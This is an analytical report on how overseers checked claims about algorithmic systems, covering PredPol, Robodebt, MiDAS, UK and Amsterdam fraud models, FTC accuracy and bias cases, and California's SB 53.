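
Crime prediction software raises a similar problem, because its best-known claim was a comparison. PredPol, a Californian company, sold software that marked small boxes on a map where it predicted crime. According to Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'*, a company representative's email signature described the predictions as "twice as accurate" as those of veteran police officers. The company's website said the software had predicted twice as much crime as experienced analysts in six-month randomised trials. The accompanying chart had no label on its vertical axis, so readers could not tell whether the software had predicted 2% of crimes or 40%.

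The claim appears to come from trials that Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, later published in full. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Brantingham, had also put together sales material for PredPol. Their model borrows from the study of earthquakes, in which one tremor makes others more likely nearby. It estimates the rate of crime in each box at time t as:

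λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual rate of crime, based on the past year. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime, which happened at time tᵢ. On average each crime triggers θ more crimes, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades. Every day, for each shift in each police division, the software chose the 20 boxes with the highest rates, each 150 metres square, or about the size of a city block.

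The researchers tested accuracy without sending officers to the boxes being scored, since a patrol might prevent the crime and make a good prediction look wrong. In Kent, England, the software and a crime analyst each chose boxes on the same 58 days. In one division of Los Angeles, the researchers compared 117 days of the software's predictions with 117 days of an analyst's. The software's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes.

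They also tested the effect on crime, in three Los Angeles divisions over a total of 510 days. Each day, a random draw decided whether officers received the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked identical, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew about the difference. Patrols based on the software reduced crime by an estimated 7.4% on average. The estimated effect of patrols based on the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

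This is much stronger evidence than most vendors have. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the software was just used on quieter days, and analysts' maps are a sensible comparison because many forces already use them. But "twice as accurate" is near the top of the measured range. The accuracy tests also involved only two analysts, one in each country, and neither was a patrol officer relying on experience. One method had a significant effect and the other didn't, but that isn't enough to show that the two effects differed.

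### What a hit rate of 0.5% means

A later analysis seemed to contradict the claim completely. By 2023, PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica. That year, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police in 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a box and a shift lasting 11 hours and 15 minutes. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

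The journalists left out 129 boxes that police cars had visited, in case the officers had deterred a crime. Including them made little difference. The main limitation of the data is that victims report fewer than half of crimes, so some of the apparent failures may have been correct predictions.

A hit rate this low sounds damning, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison. Crime is rare in any one place, so almost every box will be quiet on almost every shift. Imagine a town of 700 boxes with one burglary per shift, where each method chooses 20 boxes:

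| Method | Chosen boxes that have a burglary | Burglaries that fall in the chosen boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.14% | 3% |
| Map of last year's burglaries | 0.25% | 5% |
| Prediction software | 0.5% | 10% |
| Perfect foresight | 5% | 100% |

In this example, 99.5% of the software's predictions are wrong, yet it is three and a half times better than chance and twice as accurate as a simple map. Even a perfect forecaster would be wrong on 19 of every 20 boxes, because there are more boxes than burglaries. Plainfield had the same problem, with about 80 predictions a day and never more than 22 reported crimes of any type.

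Comparison with random placement shows whether the software has learned anything. Comparison with the simple map matters more to a buyer, since police have long known that crime clusters in certain places and can draw such a map cheaply. If the map also had a hit rate of 0.5%, the software would add nothing. The Markup's article gives neither comparison, so it can't show that the software was worse than the alternatives, but it does show that the predictions were a poor guide to where a particular crime would happen. At a hit rate of 0.5%, officers would have to watch 200 boxes, each for a whole shift, to expect one reported crime of the predicted type.

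Praise from customers was also unreliable. According to Techdirt, PredPol's contract with Alhambra, California, required city officials to provide testimonials on request. In Plainfield, a sergeant praised the software on the company's website and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the areas it flagged. Plainfield officials later told The Markup they had never used it to direct patrols.

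### What the Los Angeles inspector general could establish

The Los Angeles police kept using the software after the trials, and their civilian overseers later asked what it had achieved. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) also covered LASER, a programme that identified "chronic offenders". The inspector general, Mark Smith, found that the police had run the programmes inconsistently and had sometimes tracked information poorly, as MyNewsLA reported, but he could not establish whether the programmes had reduced crime. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* quotes him cautioning against "drawing strong conclusions from the available statistics".

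The same police department had taken part in a randomised trial a few years earlier. Officers used a map chosen at random each day, so researchers could compare the results. Without that random assignment and good records of where officers went, an inspector can see that crime rose or fell but can't tell how much the software contributed. The department could have continued the comparison by using an ordinary hot-spot map on a few randomly chosen days each month. Instead, the published trial remained the best evidence for software the department kept using for years.

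The Markup also reported that Geolitica would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol software, ResourceRouter, but said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction technology. SoundThinking was still selling ResourceRouter in 2025, describing it as software that directs patrols "to help maximize their impact". To check that claim, an auditor would need to know which places the software recommended, when officers went there, and which places a simple map would have indicated. Such records may be hard to get. When The Markup asked 38 police departments where their officers had patrolled, only Plainfield supplied more than one day of data.

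## Fraud detection: assurances given to auditors and ombudsmen

Benefits agencies usually record whom they accused, how much money they demanded and what happened when people objected, so an oversight body can check a fraud detection system by recalculating a sample of its cases. In early 2017, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about national government departments, spent about three months examining one such system. His office suggested that the department test a sample of debts but did not test a sample itself. The government then used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, which turned out to be unlawful.

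### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax office records, and asked them to explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply, or left gaps, the system filled in the missing fortnights with an average of the annual figure. It then recalculated their benefits and demanded that they repay the difference. The system used a simple arithmetical rule, not machine learning.

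The rule is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. She correctly reports earning nothing. Her tax record shows that she earned A$16,900 that year, but not when she stopped working, so the system calculates her earnings as A$650 in each of the year's 26 fortnights.

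| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$650 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$250 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$3,250 |
| Debt | None | A$3,250 |

The Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), described a real case that followed this pattern. A woman said she had left her job in November 2010, although tax records showed her working there all year. The department demanded A$5,874.53, which it eventually reduced to zero. Averaging could also work in a person's favour, but nobody had measured how often it erred in either direction.

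People could avoid averaging by entering their earnings for each fortnight, but many did not realise this. The department had also stopped using its legal powers to get this information from employers, so people had to find it themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left six or seven years earlier. This saved the department so much work that it planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year under the manual process. The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

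### What the Ombudsman asked for

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. In December 2014, its lawyers advised that the legislation did not support averaging annual income to work out fortnightly benefits. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, began his investigation in January 2017, after a surge in complaints. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a much later investigation into officials' conduct, reconstructs from emails what his office requested and received:

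- On 24 January, Social Services obtained new legal advice that averaging was lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer gave it on a general basis, without details of the data that the scheme used.
- On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice about averaging, including past advice.
- On 22 February, departmental lawyers told colleagues that the request covered both the 2014 and the 2017 advice.
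- On 23 February, the department sent only the 2017 advice, after a deputy secretary approved the reply.
- On 24 February, the Ombudsman's office pointed out that a 2015 briefing for ministers said the scheme would need a change in the law. It asked for the advice behind that statement.
- On 1 March, the department sent the 2014 advice with an explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme, so the law no longer needed to change. The deputy secretary had approved this explanation too.

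Human Services had told the Ombudsman's office that it had always used averaging as a last resort. This assurance seems to have prompted the office's first request, because the office wanted to know what authority the department had to use averaging. The episode supports the view that strong claims attract scrutiny. The office then noticed that the assurance contradicted the 2015 briefing, a contradiction that many investigators might have missed.

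The Ombudsman could legally compel officials to produce documents and answer questions, but his office only made requests. It also had the 2014 advice for nearly six weeks before it published its report. The departments' concealment therefore explains only part of what went wrong.

### How officials shaped the report

On 30 January, the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report for comment. One official told colleagues this was an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", because the office was short of time and could copy and paste wording the department suggested.

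Another official wanted to remove "problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. He objected even to words such as "improve", because they implied that something was wrong with the system. He wrote that the department's position was that "there is nothing wrong with it as designed".

This absolute claim constrained the people making it, because a department that admits to no errors cannot discuss how many there are and has to contest every sentence that mentions them.

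Investigators often let an organisation correct factual mistakes in a draft. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) quotes the department's general manager for audit, who called its involvement "quite normal" and said the Ombudsman was free to reject its suggestions. But in a later job application, he boasted that he had "shaped" the report. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported that questions about Robodebt's legality appeared in a draft but not in the final version.

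### What the report said about accuracy

Glenn published his report in April 2017. He criticised the department's letters, website, staff training and planning, and recommended a comprehensive evaluation before it expanded the scheme. But he also wrote that he was "satisfied the debts raised by the OCI [the online system] are accurate", based on the information available to the department at the time.

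That condition makes the statement almost meaningless. In the example above, the department knows the woman's annual income but not when she earned it. Her false debt of A$3,250 still counts as "accurate" because the system calculated it correctly from the information it had.

Journalists had reported a 20% error rate for the scheme. Glenn correctly replied that this was the share of people who received a letter, explained the discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing. It did not measure how many debts were wrong, especially among people who never replied. Nobody knew how many were wrong, and the department told Glenn it had not modelled how many were likely to be too high or too low.

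His own examples included five complainants whose demands totalled A$16,211 before the department reassessed them and cut the total to A$1,210. These cases show that the system could be wrong by thousands of dollars when it worked as designed. They don't show how common false debts were, because people with false debts are more likely to complain.

Glenn suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had not responded. His office could have asked for 400 randomly chosen cases and had the department obtain payslips from the employers. If the employers still had the records, his office could have estimated the share of false debts to within about five percentage points. Instead, it mostly stopped at the second level of scrutiny, which is reading the deployer's documents, and examined outcomes only for people who had complained.

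### How a critical report became a defence

The Ombudsman's report initially looked bad for the government. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) emphasised that testing had been inadequate and that the department knew about the system's flaws. But the scheme resumed, and when a Senate report criticised it, the human services minister cited the Ombudsman's report in response.

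The report criticised how the department treated people but offered reassurance about whether those people owed the money, so a minister could accept every recommendation about clearer letters and still cite the Ombudsman on accuracy. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in its history of the scheme, says Glenn determined that it was operating consistently with legislation and policy. The Robodebt Royal Commission, by contrast, criticised his report for "abstention from comment" and a lack of clarity.

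On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt and could at most justify further enquiries. A departmental lawyer found no error of law in the decision and advised against an appeal. Other rulings reached the same conclusion, but the tribunal did not publish them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the Royal Commission's findings, notes that the Ombudsman's office seemed unaware of them.

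Several rulings contradicted the department's absolute claim, but the department applied each one only to the debt of the person concerned, so the scheme continued. By not appealing, it also avoided a public argument about the law. This weakens the view that absolute claims invite scrutiny, which assumes that a single counterexample can discredit them.

In April 2019, a second report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" in carrying out the first report's recommendations. It examined whether the department had made the agreed improvements and whether they had achieved their aims, so it started from the first report's view of the problem. Five months later, the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, and the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2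 billion in 2020.

### What the later inquiries found

In July 2023, the Royal Commission found that the departments had "acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office", according to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues*. It also blamed the Ombudsman for failing to examine the scheme's legality, obtain his own legal advice, deal adequately with the accuracy of debts or correct the public record. The Canberra Times quotes the Commission's conclusion that the 2017 investigation "did more harm than good" and gave the scheme's supporters "a shield against criticism".

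Glenn had accepted some responsibility in his evidence to the Royal Commission, saying that he had doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the question to a tribunal. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office under a new head, said that the missing documents had made it harder for the office to determine whether the scheme was lawful.

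In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had "engaged in serious corrupt conduct" and that the other four "did not engage in corrupt conduct". One of the two had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. The other, the deputy secretary who approved the replies in 2017, had "engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman".

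It did not refer either of them to prosecutors. It concluded that there was "insufficient admissible evidence" to prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions it had obtained during its investigation.

In February 2025, Parliament gave the Ombudsman stronger powers. The New Daily's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat* (2025) reports that public servants now have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that withholding reasonable assistance can be an offence. Investigators can also search departments' electronic records themselves, which makes it harder for officials to leave out an inconvenient document. But the Ombudsman had the power to compel answers in 2017 and chose not to use it, and the new powers won't help if the office is equally reluctant to use them.

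The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that departments make their algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. Such a body could have found Robodebt's flaw by working through the debt calculation by hand for one person with irregular earnings.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

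Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by automating fraud accusations. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which it promoted as a way to pay the right people, catch more fraud and reduce costs. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, the system sent the claimant an online questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount.

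Until August 2015, the system made many of its fraud findings without any human review. Claimants who later sued said that it also spread their earnings evenly over each three-month period, the same mistake Robodebt made over longer periods. Each finding was an absolute claim that someone had committed fraud, but fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two sets of records can't show.

The system sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, so some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds. As with ShotSpotter's alerts, the people responsible for the system could mistake a low number of complaints for evidence of accuracy.

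Michigan's auditor general reported on the system and on the agency's service to claimants in 2016, after the automatic findings had stopped. But the best-known error rate came from the agency itself, which began checking old cases under pressure from a federal lawsuit and a member of Congress. It reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made on its own and concluded that 20,965 (93%) did not involve fraud.

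This figure is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all unemployment claims the system handled wrongly. In the terms used for facial recognition, precision was about 7%. The agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, so the figure is more credible than it would be from an opponent.

By the end of its review in 2017, the agency had examined 40,195 fully automatic findings and judged 85% of them wrong. Of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. Staff may have prevented some errors, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases. Either way, the 44% error rate suggests that human review was a weak safeguard.

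In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. MiDAS is weak evidence that a strong claim made an auditor less careful, since the automatic findings ended before the audits appeared. It is better evidence that checking can expose errors, because a review of case files the agency had all along showed that most of its accusations were false.

### The UK model for benefit advances

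The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances on universal credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants normally wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for some of the money early. The model scores these requests for fraud risk, and staff review the high-risk ones.

Auditors questioned the department's assurances. In July 2023, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported that the department had limited ability to test whether the model treated groups unfairly, partly because many claimants skip optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. The department had promised to report to Parliament each year on how its use of data affected vulnerable people and legally protected groups.

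In its annual report a year later, the department said the model did not present "any immediate concerns of discrimination". But its internal fairness analysis from February 2024 had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity". The Guardian reported this in December 2024, after the department released the analysis to campaigners under freedom of information law. The model wrongly selected people for investigation at rates that differed by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department redacted which groups were wrongly selected more often. It had not analysed race, sex, religion or several other characteristics.

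The department's main defence was that a person always makes the final decision. Human review can prevent wrongful refusals but still leave one group more likely to face delays. If the model flags 500 of 10,000 honest claimants in one group and 200 of 10,000 in another, people in the first group are two and a half times as likely to wait longer for money they need, even if staff correctly clear all 700.

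The phrase "immediate concerns" is also hard to test, because it gives the department's judgement about a disparity without the disparity itself. Members of Parliament could have questioned that judgement if the annual report had given the error rate for each group. As with the bias in Britain's police database, overseers received a summary that left out the most useful results, which the deployer had.

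### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a similar idea and abandoned it. Its welfare department built Smart Check, a model to select benefit applications for further investigation. Officials hoped it would flag fewer people, find more genuine problems and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. The city later let journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examine the project, and they published their account in June 2025.

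The developers trained the model on past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. It still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, because other information about applicants can be related to their background. The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, which greatly reduced the gap in their tests.

In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on real applications. The model was again biased, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers would have, but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending about €500,000 on it.

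Officials could judge the pilot a failure because they knew how caseworkers performed and had said what would count as an improvement. They had also not yet replaced the old process, so stopping the pilot required no refunds and left no gap in the service. Robodebt, by contrast, was a budget measure that ministers expected to save money, and admitting that averaging was unlawful would have put those savings at risk.

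Amsterdam also had reason to be cautious because Dutch tax officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal over which the national government resigned in 2021. Local politicians knew that a biased fraud system could hurt them politically, and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed Smart Check even before the pilot.

Modesty therefore seems an unlikely explanation for the city's willingness to test. The city wanted a system that was both fairer and more effective than experienced staff, but officials did not claim success before they had the results.

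The British cases also suggest that modest claims about a system are neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be tested. The Home Office commissioned laboratory tests of its new police algorithm and still called it "without bias". Auditors publicly noted in 2023 that the Department for Work and Pensions had limited ability to test for unfairness, but more than a year later the department still had no analysis by race or sex.

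Modest claims may still make it easier to act on a bad result. Amsterdam's officials could drop Smart Check by saying that an experiment had not worked. If they had promised an unbiased system, the same pilot would have shown that they had misled the council, giving them a stronger motive to dispute the findings or keep them private.

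## Regulatory scepticism and laws that require proof

An oversight body that cannot rely on a deployer to be candid has to decide how much to believe before it sees any evidence. Regulatory scepticism means withholding belief in a claim until the evidence is strong enough to support it. Research on financial auditors distinguishes two standards, neutrality and presumptive doubt. A neutral auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, while an auditor who applies presumptive doubt assumes some error or dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise.

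US auditing standards generally call for neutrality, but auditors must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, where fraud is common. An AI regulator could similarly stay neutral about most of a vendor's statements but start from doubt when the vendor claims that a system has no bias.

### How far auditors trust an explanation

In *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2014), Luc Quadackers, Tom Groot and Arnold Wright tested whether neutrality or a general distrust of other people better predicts how sceptical auditors are. They measured both traits with questionnaires. They also gave 96 auditors from a large accounting firm in the Netherlands a case in which management explained an unexpected figure in the accounts, and varied whether the client's internal controls were strong or weak. Distrust was the better predictor of sceptical judgements, especially when the controls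 were weak. The study didn't show that the most sceptical auditors were right, but it suggests that two inspectors could read the same assurance from a police force and differ on whether to check it.

Employers can also discourage doubt. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Joseph Brazel and colleagues asked auditors to evaluate a subordinate who had investigated a suspicious inconsistency. The auditors gave lower ratings when the investigation found no misstatement, even though it had been reasonable to look. An inspector who expects the same treatment has a reason to accept a confident claim without checking it, since most checks of good systems will find nothing.

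### The cost of too much doubt

Doubt can also lead inspectors to require more testing than necessary. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are faulty, that a sound system passes a test 90% of the time, and that a faulty one passes 30% of the time. An inspector approves a system once the chance of a fault is below 5%. A neutral inspector who knows the true fault rate needs two independent passes, which bring the chance down to 2.7%. An inspector who presumes that 80 of the 100 are faulty needs four passes.

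| | Two passes required | Four passes required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound systems approved, out of 80 | 64.8 | 52.5 |
| Faulty systems approved, out of 20 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The doubtful inspector blocks about 12 more sound systems to stop fewer than two more faulty ones. Ignoring the cost of the tests, this is worthwhile only if approving a faulty system does at least seven or eight times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That is plausible for software that can get people arrested, but less so for software that sorts a police force's post.

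The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* argues that health information in cereal advertisements could do a great deal of good if it was right and little harm if it was wrong. A regulator that demanded near-certainty would have kept useful information from the public.

### How the US substantiation rule works

American advertising law avoids having to guess at a company's honesty by requiring it to hold evidence. Substantiation is evidence for a claim that its maker must have at the time of making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, applies the rule in five steps, which the FTC (1984) set out in a policy statement:

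1. The rule covers objective claims, whether the company states or implies them. "Detects 98% of AI-written text" is objective, while "the future of security" gives nobody anything to test.
2. An objective claim implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none, so making it without one is deceptive.
3. The evidence must exist before the claim appears. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, explains that an unsupported claim breaks the law even if it turns out to be true.
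4. The level of proof depends on the claim. A company that says "tests prove" must have the tests. Otherwise the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts consider reasonable.
5. Later evidence has a limited role. It may persuade the FTC to drop a case or narrow an order, or help it to interpret older tests, but a company cannot make up for missing evidence by running new tests.

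The rule makes the lack of evidence an offence in itself and doesn't presume that the claim is false. The FTC can therefore win a case without showing how often a product fails. This is almost the reverse of the English presumption about computer evidence.

### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

The facial recognition company IntelliVision made claims such as "zero gender or racial bias" on its website from late 2018 to early 2024. It also said that it had trained its software on "millions of faces". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, it had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. The website also claimed that the company had trained on "millions of images". That might have been literally true, since twenty variants of each face would make two million images, but the variants would not have added any new people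 to the training data.

The company had also sent its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests facial recognition and publishes the results. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023, none of the company's algorithms was among the 100 best at avoiding missed matches, although it had told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* pointed out that independent tests contradicted the advertising.

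FTC Commissioner Ferguson addressed the several meanings of "bias" in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He said that unequal error rates were not necessarily the best definition, and that other definitions might consider the developers' intentions or diligence. But IntelliVision had not said which meaning it intended, so it had to substantiate every reasonable one, including equal error rates. On this reading, ambiguity increases the amount of proof a company needs. By the rule of three, no test could substantiate a literal claim of zero difference.

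The settlement bars the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent and reliable testing. According to the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the order lasts 20 years, with certain exceptions. The company must record how many images and different people each test used, along with any information that "calls into question or contradicts the results", which would be called defeaters in an assurance case. Each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

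### Workado and Pieces: rates without their conditions

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had not built the model behind the tool or tested it on the marketing copy and other everyday writing that customers submitted. It relied on results published online by the model's developers, who had trained the model on abstracts of scholarly articles.

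The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) reports that the model classified AI-generated text from outside academia with about 53% accuracy, but the agency's press release gives 53% as the accuracy on "general-purpose content". Even a regulator correcting an unqualified accuracy rate can therefore leave unclear which texts its own figure covers. If the 53% covers only AI-generated text, the model missed nearly half of it, and the figure would not measure how often the model labelled human writing as AI-generated.

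The proposed order, which would also last 20 years, required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about a product. Customers and competitors could then do some of the checking.

Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so even at that limit about 54 of them could have contained a severe error.

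The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate". Under the settlement, as Fox describes it in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, Pieces must either define any such measure and explain how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its error rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true error rate, but it did require the information that an outsider would need to start checking one.

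### Evolv and the weapons it missed

Evolv sells AI-powered walk-through weapons scanners, which more than 800 American schools use. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons. In October 2022 a scanner had reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. After the stabbing, school officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

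The press release doesn't specify what that is a percentage of, but it probably means that about half of the people carrying nothing dangerous set off an alarm, or some 500 in a school of 1,000. Ferguson, who also wrote a statement on this case, calls it the false positive rate. If it meant instead that half of all alarms were false, the other half would have been real weapons, which would be extraordinary for a school. Either setting undermined the advertising, because the company had promised both to find weapons and to ignore harmless belongings.

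Evolv cited a report by a sports security centre as validation from a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that the company helped design the tests, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that the public version was 25 pages long, while a 52-page version showed that the scanners detected only 58% of knives. In 2022, someone mistakenly released the longer version to IPVM, a firm that reports on security technology.

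The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' performance and lets some schools cancel their contracts. The company admitted no wrongdoing and said that the FTC had challenged its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products. Advertising law does cover what a company claims about its products rather than how well they work, so schools can't learn from the settlement how many knives the scanner will miss.

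### Rite Aid: a deployer with no promise to rely on

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from about 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC's complaint (2023), the first vendor gave no assurance in its contract that the product was accurate or reliable, and disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor's alerts described a "probable" match and advised discretion.

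Rite Aid didn't ask either vendor for test results, and it didn't measure false alerts during its pilot or afterwards. Its employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

The company could have found the problem in its own records. In one five-day period, a single photograph produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Another photograph, from the Bronx, New York, produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff acted on false alerts by following customers, ordering them to leave, calling the police and, in one case, searching an 11-year-old girl.

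This case weakens the idea that modest claims make buyers careful, because both vendors warned of errors and Rite Aid still tested nothing. A blanket disclaimer mainly protected the vendor, and it may have been too vague to help Rite Aid, since it gave no error rate that the company could have compared with its alerts.

The FTC treated Rite Aid's failure to prevent foreseeable harm from its facial recognition system as an unfair practice. It did not accuse the company of exaggerating the system's accuracy, and Rite Aid had told staff not to reveal that the system existed. Under the settlement, as the FTC describes it, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security for five years and must have proof of accuracy before it deploys any similar system. A law that covers only claims could not have imposed these requirements, because Rite Aid had made no claims about the system.

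### US enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC kept pursuing these cases after the change of administration in January 2025. It had finalised the IntelliVision order shortly before, by five votes to none. Ferguson, who had supported the complaints against IntelliVision and Evolv, then became chairman. Under him, the FTC brought the Workado case in April 2025 and approved the final order by three votes to none.

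The FTC has withdrawn at least one AI order. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required the agency to review past orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened innovation. On 22 December, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that this was the first such action under the plan. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the original order banned a service that probably helped users write false or misleading product reviews.

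The FTC's case against Rytr concerned what customers might do with its tool, so setting aside the order leaves the substantiation rule intact. The decision may matter more for cases like Rite Aid's. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. Rite Aid's records contained plenty of such evidence, but a regulator that waits for it will act later.

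*The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) discusses a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. An executive order had required the agency to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs. The agency has applied that federal law to a claim of no bias, and could therefore end up using it against states that try to reduce bias.

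### California's rule on catastrophic risk

A related rule in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping someone make biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also not mislead others about whether they follow their published safety framework. Only these large developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

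California's SB 53 demands less than the substantiation rule because it exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, after running tests that were too easy to reveal the ability. Under a substantiation rule, a regulator could ask whether the tests supported the word "cannot". Under SB 53, the state's attorney general would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, and the developer could answer that it had honestly and reasonably relied on the tests.

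SB 53 applies beyond advertising, so a developer's safety report or its answer to a legislator could also count as a misleading statement. The law does not cover a police force's claims about its cameras.

### What these laws miss

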